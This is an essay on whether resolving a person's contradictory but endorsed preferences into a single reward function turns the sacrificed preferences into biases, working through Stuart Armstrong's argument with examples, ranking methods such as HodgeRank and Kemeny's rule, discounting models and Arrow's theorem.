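# Contradictory Preferences, One Reward Function, and Whether the Endorsed Preferences It Sacrifices Become Biases

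## The claim that an endorsed preference can become a bias

People often have conflicting preferences and endorse both. Someone can value candour and kindness, or adventure and a settled home, and on reflection wish to give up neither. Economists and philosophers have long tried to describe what a person wants with one consistent ranking of outcomes, and some AI researchers now look for such a ranking to give to machines. No consistent ranking can satisfy two conflicting preferences in every case, so any such ranking sacrifices some preferences. In August 2021 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, concluded that a sacrificed preference can turn out to be a bias even if the person endorses it. The dispute over that conclusion belongs to ethics and the theory of rational choice, and it depends largely on what "bias" means.

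### One person, two endorsed preferences

Ruth loves a cooked breakfast and wants to stay slim. This morning she can have bacon or porridge. She prefers the bacon for its taste and the porridge for her weight.

A person has a preference when she ranks one outcome above another, whether or not her choices follow that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from the total preference a person holds all things considered. Ruth has two partial preferences that are contradictory, which here means that no single consistent ranking of outcomes can satisfy both.

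There is decent evidence that real people have conflicting preferences, as Ruth does. *Goal Priming in Dieters* (Papies, 2012) reviews research on chronic dieters, people who keep trying to control their weight and keep lapsing. One field experiment took place in a butcher's shop that smelled of grilled chicken and had free meat snacks on the counter. Chronic dieters ate more of the snacks than other customers did. When a poster advertised a low-calorie recipe, the dieters ate fewer, while the other customers ate about as much as before. Papies interprets this as a conflict between two goals, enjoying food and controlling weight, with cues in the surroundings helping to determine which one guides behaviour. The experiment used only one shop and one poster, and the researchers counted snacks and asked about dieting but did not ask whether customers approved of their own appetites.

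An endorsed preference is one that the person, on considering it, agrees with and wants to keep. Ruth endorses both her preference for pleasure and her preference for being slim. She thinks her life would be worse if her breakfasts were joyless or if she let herself go.

In replies to readers of his 2018 post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong distinguished rejecting a preference from endorsing its opposite. "I want to be thin" and "I want to be fat" endorse opposite preferences, while someone who says "I don't want to care about my weight" endorses neither and wants to be rid of the concern altogether. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count. Ruth could have one too, such as thinking that short-term pleasures should count for less than they do. But that would only make the pleasure of bacon count for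 less, and she could still endorse the pleasure.

An observer could not work all this out just by watching Ruth eat, because taking the bacon looks the same whether she is getting what she wants or lapsing from it. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* points to further signs: sadness about gaining weight, shame about a lack of discipline, and steps taken in advance to keep bacon out of reach. But to read shame as a sign of a preference, the observer already needs a normative assumption about which features of a person count as preferences and which as biases. Such an assumption cannot be derived from behaviour. Most people share enough of these assumptions that they hardly notice making them.

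### What it takes to have one function

A reward function assigns one number to each outcome or course of events, and the aim is to make that number as large as possible. Economists usually call it a utility function. If Ruth's function gives the porridge 6 and the bacon 4, it ranks porridge above bacon, and it cannot also rank bacon above porridge, because 4 is not larger than 6. A function u represents her preferences when u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B.

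According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences can have such a representation only if they are transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if a person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda may neither prefer one nor consider them equally bad. Incomplete preferences differ from contradictory ones, in which a person has conflicting rankings of the same pair rather than no ranking.

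A resolution is any procedure that turns a person's contradictory preferences into one reward function. Armstrong's 2018 post has an AI system do the work, extracting a consistent function from the inconsistent data about a single human. But the idea doesn't depend on machines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways to handle clashing preferences that people use without any:

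- convert every aspect into one unit, such as money, and add up;
- treat options as equal wherever two aspects disagree about them;
- side with the majority of aspects;
- weigh the aspects by intuition, case by case;
- revise one of the conflicting preferences until the clash shrinks.

Some of these would serve Ruth badly. She has only two aspects, so when they disagree there is no majority to side with. Declaring a tie at every disagreement would let a trivial gain in weight cancel an enormous pleasure. She probably already weighs the two intuitively, but her judgments may conflict from one day to the next, so this yields a reward function only if she somehow keeps them consistent.

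This discussion covers only conflicts within one person. The same techniques appear in politics, where the clashing preferences belong to different people, but that is a separate problem and raises questions of fairness between people that do not arise in Ruth's case.

Any method of resolving contradictory preferences will sacrifice some preference, in one of three ways. Other preferences may outweigh it in particular cases, so that the pleasure of eating bacon still counts, but not enough to decide what to eat this morning. The method may drop the preference altogether, so that the pleasure counts for nothing. Or it may reverse the preference, so that the pleasure counts as a reason against eating bacon.

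### Armstrong's argument, step by step

Armstrong's 2021 post was mainly about the many different things people call biases, from limited computing power to weakness of will. Endorsed preferences have one very short entry in his list. He observes that people have contradictory preferences and that resolving them into a single reward function will sacrifice some, including some that people "endorse and agree with". He concludes, "So endorsed preferences can themselves become biases." He adds that a bias of this sort is the same type of object as an endorsed preference, so Ruth's liking for bacon can become a bias without changing.

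The reasoning goes by quickly, and it helps to spell it out:

1. Some of a person's preferences contradict one another.
2. A reward function is consistent.
3. So any resolution of her preferences into one reward function sacrifices some of them.
4. Some of the sacrificed preferences are ones that she endorses.
5. Whatever pulls a person away from her reward function is a bias.
6. So some preferences that she endorses are biases.

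Preferences that seem to contradict one another can turn out to be consistent when described more fully. In *consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), a person seems to prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, which would keep her travelling between them forever. But if she lives in one city, works in another and spends her weekends in the third, the travelling makes sense. Likewise, it is consistent to want food before lunch but not after it. Ruth's preferences still conflict when described fully, because she wants the pleasure and the slimness on the same morning, from the same plate.

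If two preferences really contradict each other, the sacrifice in step 3 follows by definition. Compromise spreads the sacrifice around but does not avoid it. If Ruth eats bacon on Sundays and porridge the rest of the week, she sacrifices her preference for slimness on Sunday and her preference for pleasure on the other six days. She may well be happier with that than with either extreme, and Armstrong's 2018 post allows for such gains from intermediate levels of indulgence.

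The earlier steps do not imply that any of the sacrificed preferences are endorsed. Suppose that each of a person's conflicts set an endorsed preference against an unendorsed one, such as a belief in fair treatment against a prejudice she is ashamed of. A resolution could then drop the unendorsed preference each time, and she would lose nothing she wanted to keep. Armstrong therefore needs at least some conflicts between two endorsed preferences. This seems to me the safest of his assumptions, if only because cases like Ruth's are so common.

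This is probably the safest of his assumptions, since cases like Ruth's are so common.

There is also a small difference between a preference being sacrificed and it pulling a person away from the function. If the resolution merely outweighs Ruth's taste for bacon, the taste is still in the function, with less weight than she sometimes gives it. Only the extra weight she gives it on mornings when she eats bacon, even though the function scores porridge higher, departs from the function. It would be more accurate to call that extra weight the bias, rather than the preference. Armstrong's conclusion fits best where the resolution drops or reverses a preference that still influences her behaviour.

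### Two senses of "bias"

The larger difficulty is in step 5. In the relative sense, a bias is whatever leads a person to act against a given reward function, whether or not it is a mistake. Armstrong uses a formal version, in which an agent has a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behavior. The bias is the difference between that planner and a perfectly rational one.

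In the error sense, which is closer to ordinary usage, a bias is a tendency that is a mistake by the person's own standards or by some independent standard. The essay *What's a Bias, Again?* calls a bias "a certain kind of obstacle to our goal of obtaining truth". Writers easily slip between the senses. The Alignment Forum's *Heuristics & Biases* begins with the ways in which human reasoning differs from that of an ideal agent, which sounds relative, but in the same sentence it equates biases with "systematic errors". Armstrong's list also mixes the two senses. It includes prejudices, which he describes as reactions that people don't consciously endorse and would prefer to be rid of, so these are mistakes by the person's own standards.

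The argument succeeds if it is read in the relative sense, at least for preferences that a resolution drops or reverses, but its conclusion is then modest and depends entirely on the reward function. If the bacon gets 6 and the porridge 4 instead, Ruth's wish to be slim becomes the bias on any morning when it leads her to choose the porridge. Ruth is the same in both versions, so which of her preferences counts as a mistake should not depend on the weights somebody chose.

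If "bias" means an error, the conclusion is striking, but the steps no longer support it. An endorsed preference can be a mistake. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes people who want to be slim because they expect it to improve their health, happiness or status, and who could become slim and find that it didn't. If that happened to Ruth, she could reasonably say she had been wrong to want it. But her mistake would be a bad forecast, and it would be a mistake even if no one had ever built a reward function for her. A preference can be mistaken in this way without losing out in a resolution, and losing out doesn't show that it was mistaken.

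To conclude that a sacrificed preference is mistaken, the argument also needs the premise that the resolved function has authority over Ruth, so that departing from it is an error by a standard that binds her. Most of the disagreement about Armstrong's claim is about whether any resolution has such authority and where it would come from.

The sense of "bias" matters in practice. Suppose a machine plans Ruth's meals with her resolved function as its goal. If her liking for bacon is a bias only in the relative sense, it doesn't match the function, but that mismatch is no reason to talk her out of eating bacon. If the liking is an error, steering her away from it looks more like correcting her arithmetic. A designer who has established only the relative claim still needs an argument that the liking is an error before acting as if it were.

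### Why anyone wants a single function

One motive for altering Ruth's preferences, despite all this trouble, is to give a machine a goal. Armstrong said he wanted to construct or extract human preferences to have "something we can give AI as a goal". Treating preferences as the goal is a wider habit in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this habit "preferentist" and criticises it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, finds that alignment strategies still tend to assume that a machine aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values.

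An older motive is to measure welfare. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied, though few of them would count every preference. On such a view, the porridge makes Ruth better off by one of her contradictory preferences and worse off by the other, so anyone judging how well she is doing overall has to combine the two.

The remaining motive is Ruth's own. She has to eat something, and circular preferences give her no guidance. They may also leave her open to a trader who charges her a little for each swap until she is back where she began. Still, she needs much less than a reward function to choose breakfast. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't have to rank the other four. A machine that will act for her in situations she has never considered needs far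 more of the ranking, so the pressure to resolve everything is greatest there.

People have taken four positions on the sacrificed preferences. Some accept the relative sense, in which a bias is whatever departs from the resolved function. *Consistencies as meta preferences* takes a position close to this, treating consistency as a "retrospective judgement" made after settling which preferences are the true ones. Others think that a contradiction reveals a mistake about what the person truly wants, so the losing preference is a bias in the error sense. Defenders of the overruled value reject both views, saying that it is still a value and leaves a remainder, a continuing claim on the person that shows, for instance, in fitting regret. Still others reject the demand for a single function, in part because a person's values may be incommensurable, with no common scale on which to trade one against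 another.

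## What a single reward function has to give up

Whether it is fair to call a sacrificed preference a "bias" may depend on how much of it remains in the reward function. Which preferences are sacrificed, and how much of each, depends on the kind of contradiction and how it is resolved.

### Outweighed, dropped and reversed

Suppose a function scores each breakfast by adding its effect on Ruth's figure to w times the pleasure it gives her. If w is positive, slimness still outweighs pleasure on some mornings. If w is zero, pleasure doesn't count, and if w is negative, pleasure lowers the score.

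Imagining tastier bacon, with nothing else changed, distinguishes these cases. If slimness merely outweighs pleasure, the function will prefer the bacon to the porridge once the bacon is tasty enough. If the function has dropped pleasure, tastier bacon makes no difference, and if it has reversed pleasure, tastier bacon gets a lower score.

Whether a reward function gives up a preference also depends on how broadly the preference is described. Suppose Ruth ranks this plate of bacon above this bowl of porridge, and the function scores the porridge higher. The function has reversed her ranking, but it may still count pleasure as good at every meal. A method that reverses a ranking of two particular options may therefore only have outweighed the broader concern behind it.

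People's preferences can contradict one another in at least three ways:

- In a cycle, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- In a conflict over time, she ranks two outcomes one way in advance and the other way when the moment comes.
- Her choice can also flip with the description of the options, although the outcomes stay the same.

### A cycle worked in full

On a free Sunday, Ruth can visit her sister (A), go to a painting class (B) or walk in the hills (C). She prefers her sister to the class with strength 3, because people matter more to her than projects. She prefers the class to the walk with strength 2, because she wants to get good at something. She prefers the walk to her sister with strength 1, because she needs the exercise. She endorses all three preferences.

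No set of scores can match these strengths. The score differences around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero, because the loop starts and ends at the same option, but Ruth's strengths add up to 6.

The simplest way to remove the loop is to reverse its weakest comparison, changing C over A to A over C, which gives the order A, B, C. Ranked Pairs, a voting method that *p-orderings* (2025) reviews, reaches the same order by adding comparisons from strongest to weakest and skipping any that would close a loop.

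HodgeRank works differently. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed it for data such as film ratings, where cycles are common. It picks the scores a, b and c whose differences come closest to the stated strengths, which means making this sum as small as possible:

(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)²

When a person has compared every pair, the solution gives each option a reward equal to the sum of its winning margins minus the sum of its losing margins, all divided by the number of options. A gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B gets (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C gets (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

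| Ruth's preference | Her strength | Reversing the weakest link | Least-squares scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister over class (A over B) | 3 | kept | kept, at strength 1 |
| Class over walk (B over C) | 2 | kept | dropped: a tie |
| Walk over sister (C over A) | 1 | reversed | reversed, at strength 1 |

In effect, least squares takes the surplus of 6 and subtracts a third of it from each link, so that 3 becomes 1, 2 becomes 0 and 1 becomes −1. Jiang and colleagues measure the loss in squared strength, summed over the links. Ruth's original preferences total 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The scores account for 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 of that. The other 12 is lost, and it belongs to a pure loop in which each option beats the next by 2.

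Which endorsed preference is lost therefore depends on the method. Ruth's preference for the class over the walk is twice as strong as her preference for the walk over visiting her sister, yet least squares drops the stronger preference, while the weakest-link method keeps it. Least squares also reduces the strength of her preference for visiting her sister over going to the class from 3 to 1. If this Sunday's class were the last of the year, and that added 2 to its value, Ruth would still prefer to visit her sister, but the least-squares function would rank the class higher.

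If all three links were equally strong, the weakest-link method would have no basis for choosing which one to remove. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) notes that the result of Ranked Pairs then depends on which links one happens to remove. Least squares would give all three Sundays the same score and drop all of Ruth's preferences about them.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part, which a single reward function drops, to judge how far to trust the scores. Where it is large, they see no reason to think the scores more informative than the cycle. They note that a cycle need not be a mistake in reporting a true ranking, since one person can easily end up in one by judging the options on several criteria. In Ruth's case, 12 of the 14 units are in the loop, so her scores are weak evidence that her preference for the walk was a mistake.

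Least squares can also reverse a preference when there is no cycle. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 10 and A to C by 1. Her order is A, B, C, but the strengths are inconsistent, because the first two imply that she prefers A to C by 11. Least squares gives scores of 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, which puts B above A because she prefers B to C so strongly. If the scores only had to match her ranking, they could have kept her preference for A over B.

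### Which links to cut

The weakest preference in a cycle is easy to spot among three options, but with thirty the cycles overlap, and dropping one preference may break several cycles at once.

Computer scientists draw the options as points, with an arrow from each preferred option to the less preferred one. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set, or the one with the least total strength. Jiang and colleagues show that finding the set with the least total strength amounts to Kemeny's rule, a voting method that picks the order that disagrees with the fewest comparisons.

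Finding it is hard. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays reasonably fast as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is true even in a tournament, where exactly one arrow joins every pair of options. *The Parameterized Complexity of Packing Arc-Disjoint Cycles in Tournaments* (2018) notes that the tournament case was an open question for a long time.

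The hardness matters less for a person whose preferences are mostly consistent. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (Bessy, Fomin and colleagues, 2009) shows how to shrink any tournament that needs k cuts to an equivalent one with only slightly more than 2k options, so a person with a thousand options and three contradictions is an easy case. For a person with many more contradictions, a designer can use a good approximation or least squares, whose running time grows only with the cube of the number of options. The designer might well choose least squares for its speed rather than for how well it reflects what Ruth cares about.

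A designer who does look for the minimum still has to define "least". Suppose the designer can make some of Ruth's preferences consistent by giving up either one preference of strength 3 or two of strength 2. Counting preferences favours giving up the one, and so does adding up strengths, since 3 is less than 4. But adding up the squares of the strengths favours giving up the two, since they total 8 and the one counts for 9. *p-orderings* arranges several voting methods in a family indexed by a number p, with Ranked Pairs as the member for large p. Ruth's comparisons don't determine such a number. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* likewise concludes that which repair is "right" depends on how one measures the distance between the old preferences and the new.

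Two methods can rank the same options in opposite orders from the same comparisons. *Pairwise ranking* (2011) compares HodgeRank with two methods that derive scores from eigenvectors. For any two of these three methods and any two orders of four or more options, some set of comparisons produces the first order under one method and the second order under the other.

This theorem proves that such comparisons exist, but not how often real people make them. There are also limits on how far some pairs of methods can diverge. Jiang and colleagues cite a result by Saari and Merlin on Kemeny's rule and the Borda count (HodgeRank gives the same ranking as the Borda count when the data are complete). Each method always ranks the other's top option above the other's bottom option. Otherwise, the two rankings can differ in any way.

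### What no method can preserve

In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the blogger niplav compared two ways of making one person's preferences consistent. One adds or removes as few preference arrows as possible. The other applies HodgeRank with every arrow at strength 1.

Someone may rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, and fall into cycles only when comparing foods in general. A method that removes the cycles should ideally leave her rankings of fruit and dairy products unchanged. niplav ran both methods on all 33,554,432 patterns of preference over five options and checked how often each largest consistent group of options kept its internal ranking. On average, the fewest-changes method preserved 96.9% of these rankings and least squares preserved 93.2%. In a sample of 65,536 patterns over ten options, the figure for least squares fell to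 70.1%, and every consistent group kept its ranking in only about a third of the patterns.

Those figures overstate how well least squares preserves preferences, because the test counts a tie as preserving the preference. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports a perfect score for least squares on all 512 patterns over three options. Those patterns include the plain cycle, where least squares ties all three options and so loses all three preferences.

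A different weakness of the fewest-changes method is that it often returns several equally good rankings. It returned 9.4 on average for five options and about 36 for seven, though the seven-option sample was much smaller. Contradictions don't cause all of these ties, because in many of the patterns the person hasn't compared some of the options, and with no comparisons at all every ranking is equally good. A machine that needs one goal would still have to pick one ranking, and its method of picking would determine which preferences are sacrificed.

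If someone prefers every option in one group to every option in another, the fewest-changes method always ranks the first group above the second, even when preferences within a group are contradictory. niplav conjectures that the same holds for unweighted least squares, having checked every pattern with up to five options and random ones with up to thirteen. For example, someone's preferences among Sunday outings can be contradictory while the reward function still ranks every outing above a day in bed with flu.

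niplav also proved that two attractive aims are incompatible: preserving every largest consistent group in at least one answer, and keeping the number of answers manageable. The proof stacks up k separate three-way cycles like Ruth's, with everything in one cycle preferred to everything in the next.

1. A consistent group can include only two options from each cycle, so it contains one of that cycle's three links. That makes 3ᵏ different groups.
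2. Any single ranking can respect at most two of the three links in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2ᵏ of the groups.
3. To preserve them all, a method must return at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings.

Twenty cycles involve only sixty options but need at least 3,326 rankings. Any method that preserves all the groups is also slow, because writing out the answers alone takes too long.

A single reward function would preserve at most 0.03% of the groups in this example. The percentage is so low because it counts combinations of preferences rather than individual ones. The same function could respect 40 of the 60 preferences within the cycles and every preference between cycles. But it must sacrifice at least one preference in each cycle, and the comparisons alone give no reason to sacrifice one rather than another.

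### Conflict over time

Ruth's trouble with bacon may have less to do with cycles than with timing. In Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a person has a long-term reward L and a short-term reward S, and cares about the future of S much less than about the future of L. On day t she tries to maximise

R(t) = Σ [γₗ^τ L(t+τ) + γₛ^τ S(t+τ)], summed over τ = 0, 1, 2, …

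Here τ is the number of days ahead, and each day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by its discount rate, which is γₗ for the long-term reward and γₛ for the short-term one. For example, γₗ could be 0.99 and γₛ could be 0.5.

Suppose bacon gives Ruth a short-term reward of 1 and porridge a long-term reward of 0.6. On the morning itself, she prefers bacon. When she plans a day ahead, bacon is discounted to 0.5 and porridge only to 0.594, so she plans on porridge. A week ahead, the values are about 0.008 and 0.56. Each morning, bacon regains its full value and she breaks her plan. This could not happen if both rewards had the same discount rate, because they would shrink by the same proportion.

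Hyperbolic discounting, the better-known model of such reversals, divides a reward i days away by 1 + ki, for some constant k. niplav cites experiments that found this pattern in humans and pigeons. Armstrong's version has the advantage of showing which reward each repair sacrifices.

One of the three repairs Armstrong considers is to freeze today's reward function and follow it permanently. The frozen function still discounts bacon on day ten as a distant pleasure, even when day ten arrives. By then the short-term reward has (0.5/0.99)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original weight relative to the long-term one. Bacon could still outweigh porridge, but only if it tasted more than 550 times as good. Armstrong reasonably describes this as almost entirely destroying one of the person's sources of reward.

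Another repair is to give both rewards the same rate. At a rate of 0.5, a short-term reward of 1 a day is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 in total. At 0.99 it is worth 100. Raising the short-term rate from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore makes a steady stream of small pleasures count fifty times as much, and Ruth now plans to eat bacon every morning for the rest of her life. Lowering the long-term rate to 0.5 shifts the balance equally, because it cuts the long-term total from 100 to 2. This time the function overrides the preference Ruth expresses whenever she plans ahead.

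Armstrong's remaining suggestion is to look at how the person actually lives and design a consistent function that roughly reproduces that mix. Suppose Ruth rarely buys bacon, but eats it about two mornings a week when she finds it in front of her. The new function would lead to about two bacon breakfasts a week, and could do so more efficiently, perhaps without the broken plans and self-reproach. Armstrong distinguishes three ways she might see her lapses. If she sees them as a "sin", she will want them gone, which freezing would achieve. If she sees them as a "quirk", she will keep them at their present rate, and if she sees them as an "indulgence", she will keep them at a slightly lower rate.

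This seems the most humane of the three, but it relies on information the model doesn't contain. Two mornings a week may reflect only what Ruth's flatmate happens to cook. Calling an appetite a sin, a quirk or an indulgence expresses a meta-preference, so the same appetite, with the same discount rate, is something to remove or keep depending on how she regards it.

Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Armstrong, thought freezing was correct by definition, because an agent that has to design its successor now does best by its current function if the successor follows that same function. This is right about what Ruth would choose today. But tomorrow's Ruth could argue in the same way for freezing tomorrow's function, in which tomorrow's bacon has full weight. The argument lets whichever Ruth is asked decide, without explaining why her view should bind the others.

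A frozen function must also track the number of days since the freeze, because the weight of a rasher depends on it. This fits the claim in the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). A non-Markovian reward depends on history as well as the present situation, so the function can't be based only on what is on the table this morning.

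### Choices that flip with the description

Suppose Ruth chooses bacon over porridge when the packet says "85% fat-free" and porridge over bacon when it says "15% fat". A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the bacon is the same under both labels, so the function must be inconsistent with at least one of her choices.

This looks like the easiest sacrifice, because Ruth probably doesn't endorse letting a label decide her breakfast and would likely be embarrassed if someone showed her the two packets side by side. But descriptions can also draw attention to things she cares about. If she wants "crispy bacon" and recoils from "a slice of pig", the words may have brought out a love of good food and a concern for animals, both of which she endorses. In that case her flip comes from a conflict like the ones above, and discarding one description as misleading would settle that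 conflict without anyone having considered it.

One could instead count the description as part of the outcome, so that eating bacon called "bacon" and eating bacon called "pig" get different scores. Her choices would then be consistent, but the function would reward labels for their own sake, and a machine could raise its score by renaming her food.

People's preferences between gambles can reverse in a similar way. In the Allais paradox, which niplav discusses, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $5 million be worth 1 and $1 million be worth x. A person who maximises expected value makes the first choice only if x is greater than 0.89x + 0.10, which means 0.11x is greater than 0.10.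 She makes the second only if 0.11x is less than 0.10, so no value of x allows both choices.

Here she loses the special value of certainty, which many people would defend on reflection. niplav found that arrows with strengths can't represent such preferences adequately. A richer format can, but niplav found no method for resolving the preferences in it.

### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Cycles like Ruth's can arise even when each of her concerns gives a consistent ranking. For company, she ranks her sister first, then the class, then the solitary walk. For achievement, she ranks the class first, then the walk, then her sister. For exercise, she ranks the walk first, then her sister, whom she walks a mile to visit, and then the class, where she sits for three hours. Her sister ranks above the class on two of the three concerns, the class ranks above the walk on two, and the walk ranks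 above her sister on two. If Ruth follows the majority of her concerns in each comparison, her preferences form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majorities. His theorem was about combining the rankings of many voters into one, but it applies equally to the concerns of one person, provided that each concern supplies only a ranking. Suppose there are at least three options, and Ruth wants a procedure that meets four conditions:

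- It gives a consistent overall ranking whatever the rankings of the separate concerns.
- If every concern favours one option over another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the concerns rank those two.
- No single concern decides every case.

No procedure meets all four requirements. *Democracy and Interdependent Preferences* notes that such requirements on pairs of options may seem unobjectionable, which is why the result is striking.

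Economists soon applied this to individuals. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used both experiments and theory to argue that utility functions often cannot reflect people's actual preferences, even approximately, because utility requires transitivity. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause returned to the individual case in a 1986 essay, "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker".

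Ruth could avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. She might let exercise decide every case. This is less troubling than a dictator in politics, but it ignores company and achievement except perhaps to break ties. Or she might let the ranking of two options depend on a third, as the Borda count and HodgeRank do. This is how the class could overtake her sister under HodgeRank in the earlier example, because it beat the walk by a huge margin.

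The more attractive escape is to use more information than rankings contain. Suppose Ruth can score each Sunday on each concern:

| | Company | Achievement | Exercise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Class | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Walk | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Each column has the same order as before, but the totals are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't forbid this, since it concerns procedures that use only the order in each column. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* suggests reading the theorem this way, as a sign of how little one can judge from preference orderings alone.

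The three columns of scores also need a common scale. If Ruth doubles every number under achievement, the totals become 9 for her sister, 12 for the class and 10 for the walk, and her sister drops from first place to last, even though the order within each column hasn't changed. Someone has to decide how much company a given amount of achievement is worth, and that decision determines which of Ruth's endorsed preferences are outweighed.

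Measurement can only partly help with this. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, lists survey ratings, response times and willingness to pay among the data that may reveal how strong a preference is. But Ruth may reach for the bacon quickly because she loves it or because she always has it, and her response time would be the same either way. Survey ratings still have to be converted into strengths, and Jiang and colleagues describe four ways to do so, including the Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers use to train reward models. If Ruth gives two films 5 and 4 stars and another two 2 and 1, subtracting the ratings makes the two preferences equally strong, while dividing them makes her preference between the bad films much stronger.

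## The view that bias is whatever departs from the resolved function

Each way of making Ruth's preferences consistent sacrifices different ones, and we cannot tell from her comparisons alone which sacrifice is right. Armstrong accepts this. On his view, someone has to choose a method, the method yields a reward function, and "bias" means whatever still pulls her away from that function. The view is most plausible as a claim about order, that we should settle what Ruth wants before we identify her biases.

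### Why consistency comes last

Armstrong argues that we can't identify biases by keeping the preferences that fit together and rejecting the rest, because an observer can make almost any desire fit. For example, someone might want a certain amount of company in an average week, and so sometimes seek people out and sometimes avoid them. An observer could call this an error, reasoning that she either wants company or doesn't, and replace it with one or the other. He could accept it as a preference about a weekly average. Or he could treat it as a side effect of a deeper desire, such as wanting to feel connected, which television or a virtual friend might satisfy just as well.

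All three treatments produce something consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over another. Each also goes wrong if the observer overuses it. If he sees errors everywhere, he ends up deleting all her preferences. If he accepts everything, he counts every bad mood as a value. If he always looks for something deeper, he reduces her preferences to a few simple quantities, and a machine could then take away all her friends as long as it fed her well enough.

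Armstrong thinks that whether a shifting preference is a bias depends on the person's meta-preferences. His favourite film depends on his mood. He wouldn't want to lose his changes of mood, though he would like more control over them and might get rid of a few of the worst. So his shifting taste in films is not a bias, but the same shifts could be one in someone who wanted to be rid of them. This view has an advantage over simply demanding consistency, because it doesn't penalise people just for wanting complicated things.

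### The odd item in the list

Armstrong's 2021 list has nine kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What is different about the person |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | She works out only the consequences she has time to compute |
| Noisy choice | She tends to pick better options, but not reliably |
| Availability | She gives some of her information too much weight |
| Anchoring | A number she has just seen pulls her estimates towards it |
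| Prejudice | She has a reaction that she would prefer to be rid of |
| Akrasia, or weakness of will | Her short-term preferences get extra weight |
| Endorsed preference | Nothing |
| Priming | A cue makes some considerations more salient |
| Feedback loop | A recommender system shows her what she agrees with, and her views grow more extreme |

For several of these, we can describe the fault without a reward function. If Ruth runs out of time before working out what a pension will pay, her calculation is unfinished whatever she values. Akrasia is harder to describe this way, since "extra" weight means extra compared with some proper weight. Prejudice is closest to the endorsed preference, because it is the same sort of thing as a preference. But a person with a prejudice would like to lose it, so she already has a preference against it before anyone resolves her preferences into a reward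 function.

An endorsed preference has no such feature, and a change of weights alone can turn it into a bias, as with Ruth's liking for bacon. Removing that liking would take away something she wants to keep, whereas making her choices less noisy would help her get more of what she wants.

Under some definitions, a person's true preferences are those that remain once her biases are removed. This works only for biases that can be identified beforehand, but an endorsed preference becomes a bias only once the resolved function exists.

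### From weights to a function

The 2018 proposal in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* shows in detail how a preference could lose without anyone judging it defective. It has four steps:

1. List the statements that Ruth might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon", "I want to keep slim" and "short-term desires are less important". Armstrong calls these values. The AI gives each one a weight from 0 to 100, according to how strongly Ruth accepts it.
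2. For each value, record how far it endorses each reward and each other value, from −1 to 1. "I like eating bacon" endorses the bacon reward at 1.
3. Let the values that endorse or unendorse other values raise or lower those values' weights.
4. For each reward, multiply the adjusted weights by the endorsements and add them up. The resolved function is the weighted sum of the rewards.

The bacon reward, B, is 1 if Ruth always indulges and 0 if she never does. The slimness reward, S, is 0 if she always indulges and 1 if she never does. Suppose her liking for bacon has weight 60 and her wish to be slim has weight 50. With only these two values, the function is 60B + 50S. Always indulging scores 60 and never indulging scores 50, so the function favours indulging.

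Now add a meta-preference, "short-term desires are less important", with weight 30, and let it fully unendorse the liking for bacon, at −1. Values can refer to one another in circles, so Armstrong takes them one at a time in some order and lets each be affected only by those before it:

adjusted weight of v = max(0, original weight of v + Σ endorsement of v by u × adjusted weight of u), summed over every u that comes before v

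He then averages the results over all six possible orders of the three values. In three of them, the meta-preference comes before the liking for bacon, whose weight falls to 60 − 30 = 30. In the other three it stays at 60, so the average is 45. The wish to be slim keeps its weight of 50 in every order. The resulting function is 45B + 50S, which gives slimness more weight than bacon.

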